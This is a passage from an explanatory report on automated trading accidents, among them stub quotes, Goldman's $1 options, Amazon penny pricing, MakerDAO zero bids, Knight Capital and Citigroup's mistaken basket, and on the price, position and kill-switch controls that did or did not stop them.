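The harm fell on people whose orders carried no price limit, including many small investors. Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less, also sold at stub quotes. Among the cancelled trades that the CFTC and SEC staff had analysed by May, short sales made up about 70% of executions against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% in the next five minutes. A short seller who receives one cent for a share can gain at most that cent if the price falls further, and loses $39.99 if it returns to $40. Hardly anyone would choose such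 a trade, so the sellers' instructions probably hadn't ruled it out.

If a market maker's bid is a put option, as the last section described, the sellers on 6 May exercised one-cent puts at a disastrous loss to themselves. Adverse selection also worked in reverse, because only sellers who aren't checking the price are likely to accept a bid of one cent.

The laboratory's manager loses money on every late sample and so has good reason to withdraw the offer once the mistake is discovered. Market makers, by contrast, risked almost nothing by posting stub quotes, so someone else had to make them stop.

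A more capable counterparty is a danger to the laboratory, but an AI agent that checked the price before selling would have avoided the stub quotes. An owner could remove that protection by telling the agent to sell immediately at any price.

### The ban and its bands

On 5 November 2010, after receiving no comments on the proposals, the SEC approved new quoting rules for nine exchanges and FINRA, to take effect on 6 December. Market makers still had to quote both sides, but each quote now had to stay close to the national best bid and offer, the highest bid and lowest ask across US exchanges. The SEC approved the same requirements for another exchange, BATS Y-Exchange, on 18 November (Federal Register, 2010).

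| Securities and time of day | Furthest a new quote may be from the best price | Distance at which the firm must replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies' shares and some exchange-traded products, 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. | 8% | 9.5% |
| The same securities near the open and close | 20% | 21.5% |
| Other exchange-listed shares | 30% | 31.5% |

The additional 1.5% lets the market move a little before a firm has to replace its quote. When the best bid is $40, a market maker in the first group can bid as little as $36.80. If the best bid rises to about $40.66, that quote is 9.5% below the best bid, and the firm has to raise its bid to at least $37.41.

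If the stub quote in the worked example had been a bid of $36.80 for the same 1,000 shares, the first investor would have received $38,390 instead of $19,995. The second investor's stop at $36 would not have triggered.

A limit set as a percentage of the current price works for both cheap and expensive shares and moves with the market. A fixed minimum bid of $10 would be a quarter of the price of a $40 share and twice the price of a $5 one, and it would go out of date as prices changed. The SEC wanted quotes to "bear some relationship to the prevailing market price", so that fewer trades would happen at irrational prices and need cancelling. The band also gives the firm posting the quote something to lose. A firm that buys at $36.80 loses $6.80 a share if the price settles at $30, so it has to consider whether it can afford to trade there, which it didn't have to do when bidding one cent.

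The weakness of a live reference price is that it can fall with the market. If no best bid remains, the rule measures the band from the last sale. Suppose each new bid is as low as the rule allows and then trades. A $40 share in the 30% group would fall to $28.00, then $19.60, then $13.72, passing the 60% line in three steps. In the 8% group, the second step would take the price to about $33.86, more than 10% below where it started. Another new rule would then pause trading in the share if the fall took no more than five minutes.

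The band also limits price without guaranteeing much quantity. The New York Stock Exchange's rule required a displayed size of at least one round lot, usually 100 shares. If the $36.80 bid had been for only 100, the first investor would have had 400 shares left to sell.

Market makers also did not have to become more willing to trade. Nasdaq built a function that would automatically post a permitted quote for each market maker. If the market came within about 4% of a quote, the software would move the quote back out to the permitted distance. A quote that moves away as the market approaches still serves as a refusal to trade, although a sudden large order could reach it before it moved.

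Egginton and colleagues compared Nasdaq market makers' behaviour around the 2007 relaxation of restrictions on stub quoting and the 2010 ban. When restrictions applied, market makers spent more time quoting at the best price, spreads were narrower, and each trade moved prices less. But on days of excessive volatility, they found little evidence that the restrictions affected market makers' participation. The ban made one-cent executions much less likely but did not ensure that buyers would stay in the next crash.

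## Placeholder prices and zero bids that went live

The market makers who bid one cent in May 2010 had chosen that price, or an order type that could produce it. But in 2013, Goldman Sachs sent options exchanges thousands of orders at a price that came from a software error. Similar accidents have since hit online shops and cryptocurrency markets. The prices had seemed harmless because another part of the system normally prevented trades at them.

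### Goldman Sachs and the one-dollar options

Goldman ran a program that matched clients' options orders with the bank's own "axes", which SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* describes as indications of interest that depended on price, size and other conditions. An axe stayed inside the program until a suitable client order arrived, and the program then sent both to an exchange. Until then, no outsider could trade against the axe, whatever its price.

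On 20 August 2013, after Goldman introduced new matching software, a configuration error turned the axes into live orders and priced each one at $1. The SEC (2015) found that the bank sent about 16,000 of these orders to exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began. The orders were for options on shares and funds with ticker symbols beginning with I, J or K, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

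One dollar is a reasonable price for only some options. An order to sell an option worth $5 for $1 can lose $4 a share, and an order to buy an option worth ten cents for $1 can overpay by 90 cents a share. Each contract covered 100 shares. Goldman's staff stopped the program from creating more orders and began cancelling the existing ones before the market opened, but about 1.5 million contracts still traded within minutes of the opening.

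Goldman had a price check that should have caught the error, but the bank allowed a wider range of prices before the opening than during regular hours. The SEC called the pre-opening range unreasonably wide and found that a range like the daytime one would have stopped thousands of the $1 orders.

A separate control did block outgoing messages once they exceeded a certain rate, but an employee in the unit that monitored Goldman's trading systems lifted the blocks manually. The Star reported that he believed he had the authority and that nobody objected. Staff kept lifting the blocks until two minutes after the opening. The bank had not properly circulated its policy on who could lift them, and the people responsible didn't fully understand it.

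So having a person involved is not enough. The laboratory's clerk would at least have seen what each customer was ordering, whereas a block on message traffic shows only that many orders are going out, not that their prices are wrong. Someone could easily mistake it for a nuisance on a busy morning.

Goldman lost $38 million, or about $25 a contract. It could have lost $500 million, or about $333 a contract, if the exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their erroneous-trade rules. The bank's most effective protection was therefore rules that the exchanges applied after the trades.

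Goldman also paid $7 million to settle charges that it had broken the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the orders they send to exchanges. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, and said it had strengthened its controls. The SEC also criticised its procedures for introducing new software and its capital limit, which Goldman checked only every 30 minutes and which couldn't shut off orders automatically. The SEC treated the capital limit as a separate failure, but half-hourly checks could easily have missed trades that took only minutes.

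### Penny prices on Amazon

RepricerExpress, a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, sold software that adjusted Amazon sellers' prices to keep them competitive. The software was meant never to go below a seller's minimum price, so it seemed safe to leave running unattended. On the evening of Friday 12 December 2014, it cut the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's UK site to as little as one penny. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* reported that "somehow, this safeguard was ignored."

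Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) blamed a loop in which price cuts led to further cuts. This is plausible, since two programs that each undercut the other by 10% would take a £100 item to a penny in about 90 cuts if no minimum price stopped them. But Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported on the same day that the cause was unclear and RepricerExpress was still investigating.

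One seller told an Amazon forum that buyers had taken $15,000 of stock within 40 minutes, and another claimed to have lost goods worth £100,000 in two hours. The offers that the fault had already created stayed live after it was corrected. RepricerExpress's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, told EcommerceBytes (*Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*) that the company was sending correct new prices to Amazon within about an hour of hearing of the problem. Restoring the old prices took several more hours, and at 11:08 p.m. the company was still emailing customers to say it was doing so.

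Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders immediately. Whether the rest shipped depended mainly on who held the stock. Sellers who packed their own goods could cancel orders before posting them. Those who stored goods in Amazon's warehouses left dispatch to Amazon, often without reviewing orders first, and many of their orders had already left. Sellers' reports suggested that Amazon had cancelled less urgent orders but shipped priority and two-day ones. According to City A.M.'s *Amazon glitch sparks outrage as thousands of products sold for 1p*, Amazon said it could not cancel or reimburse orders it had already shipped or charged to the customer.

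The games retailer Go2Games told Channel 4 News that it had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers paid £146.59. Mehboob Rasool, who sold furniture and electrical products, said that Amazon had charged him about £4,800 in fees on 12,000 items. That is about 40p an item, forty times the price of anything that sold for a penny. These are the sellers' own early figures, and later cancellations may have reduced some of the losses.

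RepricerExpress had said that Amazon would compensate the sellers, but Amazon refused and told the sellers to seek compensation from the software company, according to Derry Daily's *Derry company in more trouble over 1p Amazon pricing error* (2014).

Amazon could already flag suspicious prices, but sellers could opt out of all such rules at once. After the accident, Doherty advised leaving the alerts on. In the week before the fault, Amazon had announced that it would end this blanket opt-out on 14 January 2015. Sellers would then have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product or accept Amazon's default limits, which were based on the product's past prices, according to RepricerExpress' *Additional Safety Measures to Avoid Amazon Pricing Errors*. Amazon would deactivate a listing if it detected a possible error.

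With this arrangement, a fault in the repricing software can't remove both minimums, provided the software can't change Amazon's. Practical Ecommerce suggested that Amazon might bar repricing tools from those fields.

A limit of this kind might also have helped a seller who used a placeholder price on purpose. In *URGENT*, an undated and unconfirmed post on Amazon's seller forum, the seller describes listing a £599 product at £10 for one minute to see how the fees would change. Thirty units sold, and the 18 that had shipped by the time of the post went for £10,602 less than their full price. The seller suspected that bots had bought the units.

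### Zero bids at MakerDAO

MakerDAO is a lending system made up of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, whose currency is ether. Borrowers lock up ether in a "vault" and receive Dai, a token meant to stay worth one US dollar. In March 2020 the ether had to be worth at least 150% of the loan. If its value fell below that, anyone could trigger an automated auction of the collateral. Holders of another token, MKR, voted on the rules and covered any shortfall.

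Bidding programs called keepers competed for lots of 50 ether. They first bid increasing amounts of Dai for the whole lot, up to a target equal to the debt plus a 13% penalty. Once a bid reached the target, they bid by offering to accept less ether for the same payment. *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) explains that the borrower got back whatever ether was left. A bid won if ten minutes passed without a better one.

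Suppose ether trades at $120, one Dai is worth one dollar, and a borrower owes 4,000 Dai against 50 ether. The collateral is worth $6,000, right at the 150% line, and the target is 4,520 Dai. The table compares an invented competitive auction with one won by a near-zero bid.

| | Competitive auction | Near-zero bid |
|---|---|---|
| Winner pays | 4,520 Dai | Almost nothing |
| Winner receives | 39 ether ($4,680) | 50 ether ($6,000) |
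| Borrower gets back | 11 ether ($1,320) | Nothing |
| MakerDAO's position after the debt | 520 Dai gained | 4,000 Dai short |

The borrower keeps the 4,000 Dai in both cases. After a near-zero bid, the winner's $6,000 comes from MakerDAO, which loses $4,000, and from the borrower, who loses the other $2,000.

The rules set no minimum bid. They relied on a rival to beat a low opening bid, but did nothing to ensure that anyone would be willing and able to do so. Low opening bids seemed harmless because any rival could have beaten a near-zero bid with an offer of 1,000 Dai and made $5,000.

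During MakerDAO's governance call on 12 March 2020, one participant asked whether $0 was a valid bid. Another replied, "Yes. Someone is getting a lot of ETH for free" (MakerDAO, *Episode 77*, 2020). The smallest possible bid was actually a billionth of a billionth of a Dai.

Panic over the coronavirus had cut ether's price by more than 30% in a few hours. Holders and automated programs rushed to trade, and Ethereum's transaction fees soared. Bids with too low a fee got stuck. Kjaeer (2021) explains in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* that many keepers' programs never checked whether a bid had gone through. Ethereum processes each account's transactions in numbered order, so if the network dropped one low-fee bid, it could not process that keeper's later bids, even those with a high enough fee.

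Only four keepers were active, according to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020). The Maker Foundation's keeper had technical trouble and could not place bids for several hours. Another ran out of Dai, and the remaining two submitted near-zero bids.

Bidding a fair price also tied up money a keeper needed for the next bid. *StableSims* (2022) notes that keepers had to lock up the Dai for each bid while the auction continued. With 100,000 Dai, a keeper could win 22 lots at 4,520 Dai each before having to sell ether, at a time when Dai was scarce and exchanges were congested. A keeper bidding almost nothing could win any number of lots and needed money only for transaction fees. People on the governance call said one such bidder paid about three times the going fee.

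Someone may have made the congestion worse on purpose. Kjaeer recounts an analysis that found signs of flooding, in which certain addresses sent cheap transactions and replaced them many times a minute. MakerDAO said there was too little evidence to establish or rule out an attack. In either case, the programs accepted the bids as their rules allowed. MakerDAO's *Governance Polls* (2021), which announces a vote on changes for 13 March, states that there was "no hack, no bug".

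The crash triggered 4,447 auctions and affected about 1,200 vaults. CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses* reports that bidders paid practically nothing for the collateral in more than a third of the liquidations, and puts losses from zero-bid auctions at $8.325 million. MakerDAO's shortfall was about 5.4 million Dai, which leaves roughly $2.9 million in losses for borrowers. One community member estimated slightly less, that borrowers lost $2.5 million more than they would have if the auctions had worked properly.

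MKR holders paid for the shortfall because the system created and sold new tokens, which diluted theirs. By 29 March it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai.

Borrowers had reason to be surprised, because many understood the 13% penalty as roughly the most a liquidation would cost them. One participant on the governance call complained that the risk was "framed as 13% and not all of it". The penalty was a charge and did not limit borrowers' losses if the auction failed. In September 2020, MKR holders rejected compensation for borrowers with 65% of the vote, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020). These holders had an obvious interest in the result because they covered the system's losses. A lawsuit filed in April had sought more than $28 million from the Maker Foundation and its affiliates.

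### A longer clock and a starting price

The changes in the 13 March vote gave keepers more time to answer a bid and made each lot larger, so that a given amount of collateral would need fewer auctions and transactions. Because the extra time could prolong auctions, MakerDAO also proposed a shorter maximum auction length. The keeper software received a better method for setting fees the same day. A year later, keepers had six hours to answer a bid, and MakerDAO's *Collateral Auction Parameter Updates* (2021) proposed reducing this to four.

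A longer bidding period makes it more likely that a rival will arrive, but the price still depends on that rival's bid. If nobody else can bid during the six hours, the near-zero bid still wins. One participant on the governance call had suggested a floor of about 50% of the market price.

MakerDAO already set a starting price when it auctioned new MKR to cover a shortfall. It first offered 250 MKR for 50,000 Dai, or 200 Dai per MKR. If nobody bid for three days, it restarted the auction at a price about 20% lower. But it let borrowers' ether go for whatever the last active bidder offered.

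A later redesign gave collateral auctions similar protection. *StableSims* describes auctions whose starting price comes from MakerDAO's price feed. If an auction runs for too long or its price falls too far, a keeper has to restart it before anyone can buy. Sales settle immediately, so bidders no longer have to lock up money for hours and can borrow it for the length of the transaction.

This works without a second bidder, but it needs a reliable price feed. On 12 March the feed's updates were also late because they had to cross the same crowded network. A late feed would start the auction too high in a falling market, which would delay the sale without underselling the ether, but it could start the auction too low in a rising market.

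### Old buy orders at Binance

In *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance described a similar problem during the crash of 10 October 2025, involving orders that people may have forgotten. Some open buy orders for tokens such as IOTX and ATOM dated back as far as 2019. When other buyers disappeared, sell orders kept trading against these old bids, and prices briefly plunged. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reported the same explanation.

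Users may have placed some of these bids as realistic offers and others as long shots, rather than as refusals to trade. By 2025 the bids were so far below the market price that they had the same effect as stub quotes, although their owners had not changed them. Those owners got tokens cheaply at the sellers' expense. The $283 million went to users affected by the fall of three other assets.

Some screens showed a price of exactly zero, which Binance attributed to a display fault after it changed the number of decimal places for certain tokens. It also said that its futures market excludes abnormal prices or gives them less weight, so a few strange trades don't force other customers' positions to close. All of this is Binance's own account. Finance Magnates' *Binance Blames “Display Issue” Behind Altcoin Crash to $0* reported that the head of the rival exchange Crypto.com wanted regulators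 to investigate exchanges that struggled to handle the crash, though he didn't name Binance.

### Why the protections failed together

Each of these numbers was safe only while another part of the system worked. Goldman's $1 orders needed the matching program to keep them inside the bank, and Amazon's sellers needed the repricing software to respect their minimums. At MakerDAO and Binance, the protection was the presence of other bidders. The chance of a loss is

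chance that the number comes into play × chance that the protection fails when it does

People tend to estimate the second term from ordinary days. Suppose a wave of auctions and a stall in bidding software each happen on one day in 100. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the same crash always causes both, they coincide every 100 days on average.

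MakerDAO was much closer to the second case, because the fall in ether that triggered the auctions also congested the network that bidders needed. At Binance, heavy selling reached the old orders just as buyers withdrew. RepricerExpress both set the prices and enforced the minimums, so a single fault could defeat both. Goldman had two separate controls, but the price check was too loose at that hour and staff switched off the message block.

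A good record on ordinary days is weak evidence that a system will avoid such failures. MakerDAO's auctions had been running since November 2019. In the year of data that Kjaeer examined, the week of the crash had 4,574 liquidations of ether vaults, and no other week had more than 200.

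## Runaway trading programs and limits that did not stop them

A deterrent price fails when somebody accepts it, but an internal limit can fail less noticeably if nobody has connected it to software that can stop a trade. On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage firm Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account that received its router's unwanted trades. In about 45 minutes, the router built up positions worth more than $6 billion, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million on them.

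### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to an old function in the router called Power Peg. While Knight was using this function, a counter added up the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped the child orders once that order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without retesting Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg could no longer stop sending child orders when a customer's order was complete.

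In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight didn't have anyone check the work. As a result, the flag turned on the new code on seven servers but still turned on Power Peg on the eighth.

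The exchange's program began on 1 August, and Power Peg processed 212 customer orders that morning. For each one, it kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and having sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

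### Why Knight's controls let the orders through

The $2 million limit was on Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. That made it a good place to catch this fault. Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The final loss was about 7% of the positions, so a block at $2 million might have kept the loss to around $140,000. But Knight had not linked the limit to any software that could refuse an order, although it did have automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

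Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, relied on people watching a screen and sent no automatic alerts. At the opening, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account. PMON didn't display the account's limit, so anyone watching had to know it already. Its reports were also late and inaccurate during heavy trading. Because the 33 Account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

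The router also had a price cap, which kept buy orders to at most 9.5% above the best offer and sell orders to at most 9.5% below the best bid, measured when the router received the customer's order. The cap didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening and were bound for the opening auction, so all 212 orders were exempt. Even if the cap had covered them, it wouldn't have limited how many orders the router could send within the permitted range, just as the laboratory's $5,000 price didn't limit quantity.

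Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

Knight had no procedure for shutting down the router once trading had started. Its technicians tried to find the cause while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Disconnecting the router would not have required them to understand the fault first.

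Knight's compliance staff had earlier concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the SEC's market access rule. According to the SEC, they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million when it quoted live prices using test data left over from a weekend exercise. Knight changed that system to stop quoting after a trade, but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 accident, in its first case under the rule.

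### Rate, loss and time to stop

The formula for an author's expected loss included the number of units taken before a stop. For a program that acts without waiting for anyone, that number is its rate of action multiplied by the time it runs. The amount at risk is therefore

exposure = rate of action × loss per action × time to stop

Knight's router averaged about 89,000 trades a minute, and each trade cost the firm an average of $115. The losses came to about $10 million a minute, or $460 million over 45 minutes. At that average rate, stopping the router after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million.

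The actual saving might have been slightly larger. The first minute probably cost less than the average minute, because the technicians hadn't yet spread the fault to the other servers. Small positions are also usually cheaper to exit than large ones.

The formula also gives the time available for a given loss. To lose no more than $1 million at Knight's average rate, someone would have had to stop the router within about six seconds, which is hardly enough time to read an alert, let alone decide what it means. A person making one such trade a minute would have lost about $5,200 in 45 minutes, so a supervisor who took that long to notice would still have kept the loss small.

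A slow program can also be expensive if nobody is watching it. Suppose an AI purchasing agent makes one mistaken purchase a minute and loses $200 each time. If its owner doesn't check it for eight hours overnight, the loss is $96,000.

With an enforced cap on a program's total position, no one has to guess how quickly a person will respond. A program that trades twice as fast reaches the cap in half the time, but its maximum position stays the same. If a human monitor has to stop the program instead, doubling the trading rate doubles the loss unless the person also reacts twice as fast.

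The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a runaway program at Citigroup in May 2021. (The PRA is the UK regulator responsible for the soundness of banks and large investment firms.) The bank's London trading firm was handling a client's order in a single stock when its router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup's staff had cancelled the client's order by 2:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, about 650,000 of them would have come after the exchange noticed.

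The problem began in January, when Citigroup asked its technology team to turn off some checks in the router because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also turned off the router's check for duplicate orders. With that check off, the people monitoring the program saw no warning.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A year later, the same Citigroup firm mistakenly sold $1.4 billion of European shares, even though many of its safeguards worked. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion across 349 stocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the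 FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator.

The screen had a field for checking the basket's value, but it depended on an outside price feed that was unavailable, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a placeholder price of −1. The trader expected to see 58 million, saw −58,000,000, and carried on. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader checked only the field with the placeholder price.

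The order system used two kinds of control. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block only warns the trader, who can dismiss the warning and continue. The table shows what each safeguard did to the mistaken basket.

| Safeguard | Type | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares on each order | Block | 58 | $248 billion |
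| Warnings about order size, basket size and normal trading volume | Warning | 0 | $0 |
| Final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion | Warning | 0 | $0 |
| Rejection because of missing data or closed markets | Block | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once selling had begun | Block | 242 | $163 billion |
| 284 alerts to monitoring staff about orders above $25 million | Warning | 0 | $0 |

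The system put 711 messages about hard and soft blocks into one pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. A warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom, but it would have been little help because, with the price feed missing, it displayed "Wave notional cannot be found" instead of a figure. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the full list. The final confirmation showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, and the trader clicked "OK".

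The remaining orders went to a program designed to spread its selling over the rest of the day. In about 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. It could have sold far more if it had tried to sell everything at once. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

One automatic control suspended an order if the stock's price had moved more than a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

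The staff who normally monitored the selling program were on leave. Their stand-ins didn't escalate the 284 alerts, and spent part of the time calling trading desks and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team e-mailed the stand-ins 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

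The trader had noticed at 9:07 a.m., when a routine check of the desk's positions showed a large and growing bet against European shares. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and the selling stopped at 9:10:30. At the average rate, those last three and a half minutes cost about $12 million.

A hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the London desk didn't get one until 11 days afterwards. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The PRA fined it £33.9 million for failings that went back to 2018 and included this incident.

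### When people stop reading warnings

A warning works only if the person who has just made a mistake reconsiders it. Citigroup's trader believed the order was for $58 million and had seen a number that seemed to confirm it. The firm had decided about a hard block beforehand, when nobody was trying to finish a trade.

People also learn to ignore frequent warnings. In November 2020, a trader on the same London desk had made another mistake after dismissing a pop-up, and said that traders often saw that message because of problems with price data and limits. Suppose a desk's software warns about 500 correct baskets a year and one that is badly wrong. A trader who overrides every warning is right 500 times out of 501, but the one mistake might cost $48 million.

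Hospitals have the same difficulty with software that warns doctors about drugs. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90% and describes how overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to miss true warnings. The review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains that in some hospital systems, a "hard-stop" may let a doctor continue, but only after a significant step such as consulting a pharmacist or specialist. The consultation brings in someone who didn't make the original mistake.

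A block can also stop a large but legitimate order, so firms have a reason to set blocks far above normal business, which can make them useless. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the investment bank Merrill Lynch did this and caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. One limit was 5 million shares an order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day (Markets Media, 2016), so a single order could have equalled 63 days of normal trading without reaching the limit. Merrill Lynch later cut other limits from as much as 25 million shares to 50,000.

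Citigroup's new $4 billion block would stop the wrong-field mistake for any intended basket above about $520,000, because that mistake multiplies the order by about 7,700. A $58 million order entered with an extra zero would still get through, since $580 million is well below the block, so the desk would depend on its $100 million basket warning to catch that error.

Who can change a block also matters. Goldman's employee lifted the bank's message blocks by hand in 2013. At Citigroup, traders made about 985 changes to the maximum order size in a system for quoting prices to clients between January 2020 and February 2021. The PRA found that they didn't know they needed a risk committee's approval. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but the other traders' limits offered little assurance if anyone on the desk could raise them.

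Practice has improved since Knight's accident. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined 10 firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many placed the checks at their own gateway, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Some still hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for the controls.

### An experiment with robots that people could not halt

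At both Knight and Citigroup, people stopped a program too late, so it would be useful to know how much the freedom to stop is worth in itself. In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) varied that freedom in a laboratory market with 137 participants, mostly in groups of eight.

Each group traded a single share over 15 periods. At the end of every period the share paid a dividend of $0, $0.25, $0.50 or $1.25 in experimental money, each equally likely, and it was worthless after the last period. The average dividend was $0.50, so the share was worth $7.50 at the start and $0.50 less in each later period. Participants received this information, but such markets regularly produce bubbles in which people pay far more than the remaining dividends are worth.

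In most groups, participants could also launch simple trading robots. A "maker" robot kept a buy order, a sell order or both in the order book at prices its owner chose. A "taker" robot waited for someone else's order to meet its owner's price and then traded against it. Everyone could still trade by hand.

The researchers expected robots to improve prices, because choosing one makes a person think ahead. They expected the largest improvement when people couldn't halt a robot and so had to choose more carefully. The table gives the average distance between the trading price and the share's true value.

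| Group | Rule for robots | Sessions | Average mispricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No robots | 4 | $1.79 |
| No Commitment | Owners could halt or replace robots at any time | 7 | $1.72 |
| Commitment | Owners could not halt a robot until the period ended | 3 | $2.09 |
| Penalty | As above, with a penalty for not launching one in time | 3 | $1.61 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment didn't show that robots affected bubbles, whether or not traders could halt them. With only three sessions in each group that couldn't halt its robots, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

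Asparouhova and colleagues also counted flash crashes and surges, which they defined as unusually large price changes within a period. Both were more common in the robot sessions, especially early on. After the researchers adjusted for differences between periods, only the Penalty group had significantly more than the manual group. They concluded that requiring traders to use robots raised the number of these events, but making robots available did not.

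Letting participants stop their robots could also add to the disorder. In the first No Commitment session, participants launched 35 robots in the opening period but kept stopping and replacing them, so no more than five ran at once. The researchers attribute the sharp price swings in that period to this switching. However, crashes were less likely in trades that included a manual order, and participants who combined robots with substantial manual trading earned more.

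More sophisticated trading programs may still produce price bubbles. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had language-model agents trade in a simulated auction, and the agents reproduced patterns from the classic experiments with people. Changing the agents' instructions made the bubbles larger or smaller.

The robot experiment measured how stopping robots affected market prices, so it gives little evidence about the value of stopping a faulty program. The robots followed their owners' settings, and even in the Commitment group people could cancel a robot's orders or trade against it. The marketplace also rejected any order that its owner didn't have the cash or shares to cover, so a participant who chose a bad robot and couldn't halt it could lose no more than they had. Knight's router, by contrast, could keep trading long after the firm had passed its limits.

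## How exchanges and brokers block, pause and cancel automated trades

A broker checks an automated order for US shares before sending it to an exchange. The exchange refuses to trade outside an allowed price range, and it can sometimes cancel a trade for a short time afterwards. Since 2010, exchanges and regulators have relied less on cancelling bad trades and more on preventing them.

### Checks before the order leaves the broker

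The market access rule, which led to the penalties against Knight and Goldman, dates from the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It requires brokers to check even the orders that customers' programs send directly to an exchange. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker's systems to reject orders that fall outside preset price or size limits, look like duplicates, or would breach a limit on total credit or capital.

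The capital limit matters most when a faulty program keeps sending orders, because each order can look normal. Suppose the program repeatedly buys 100 shares at $40. Each order is worth $4,000 and would pass any sensible check on price or size, but a $5 million capital limit would stop the program after 1,250 orders.

The rule lets each broker set its own limits, so a firm can have every required check and still set them too loosely. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* describes a case covering November 2021 to April 2026, in which a check based on a stock's average daily volume was too loose to be much use. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, apparently about the same case, reports that for shares above $50 the price check allowed orders up to 5% from the market, although the exchange's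 own guideline treated trades 3% away as erroneous. The firm also had no system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks, and its predecessor hadn't applied the price check to orders that clients amended electronically. A client could therefore have entered an order at a reasonable price and then changed it to one far from the market without triggering the check.

Other brokers have had similar trouble. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FINRA found firms setting unreasonable capital and credit limits.

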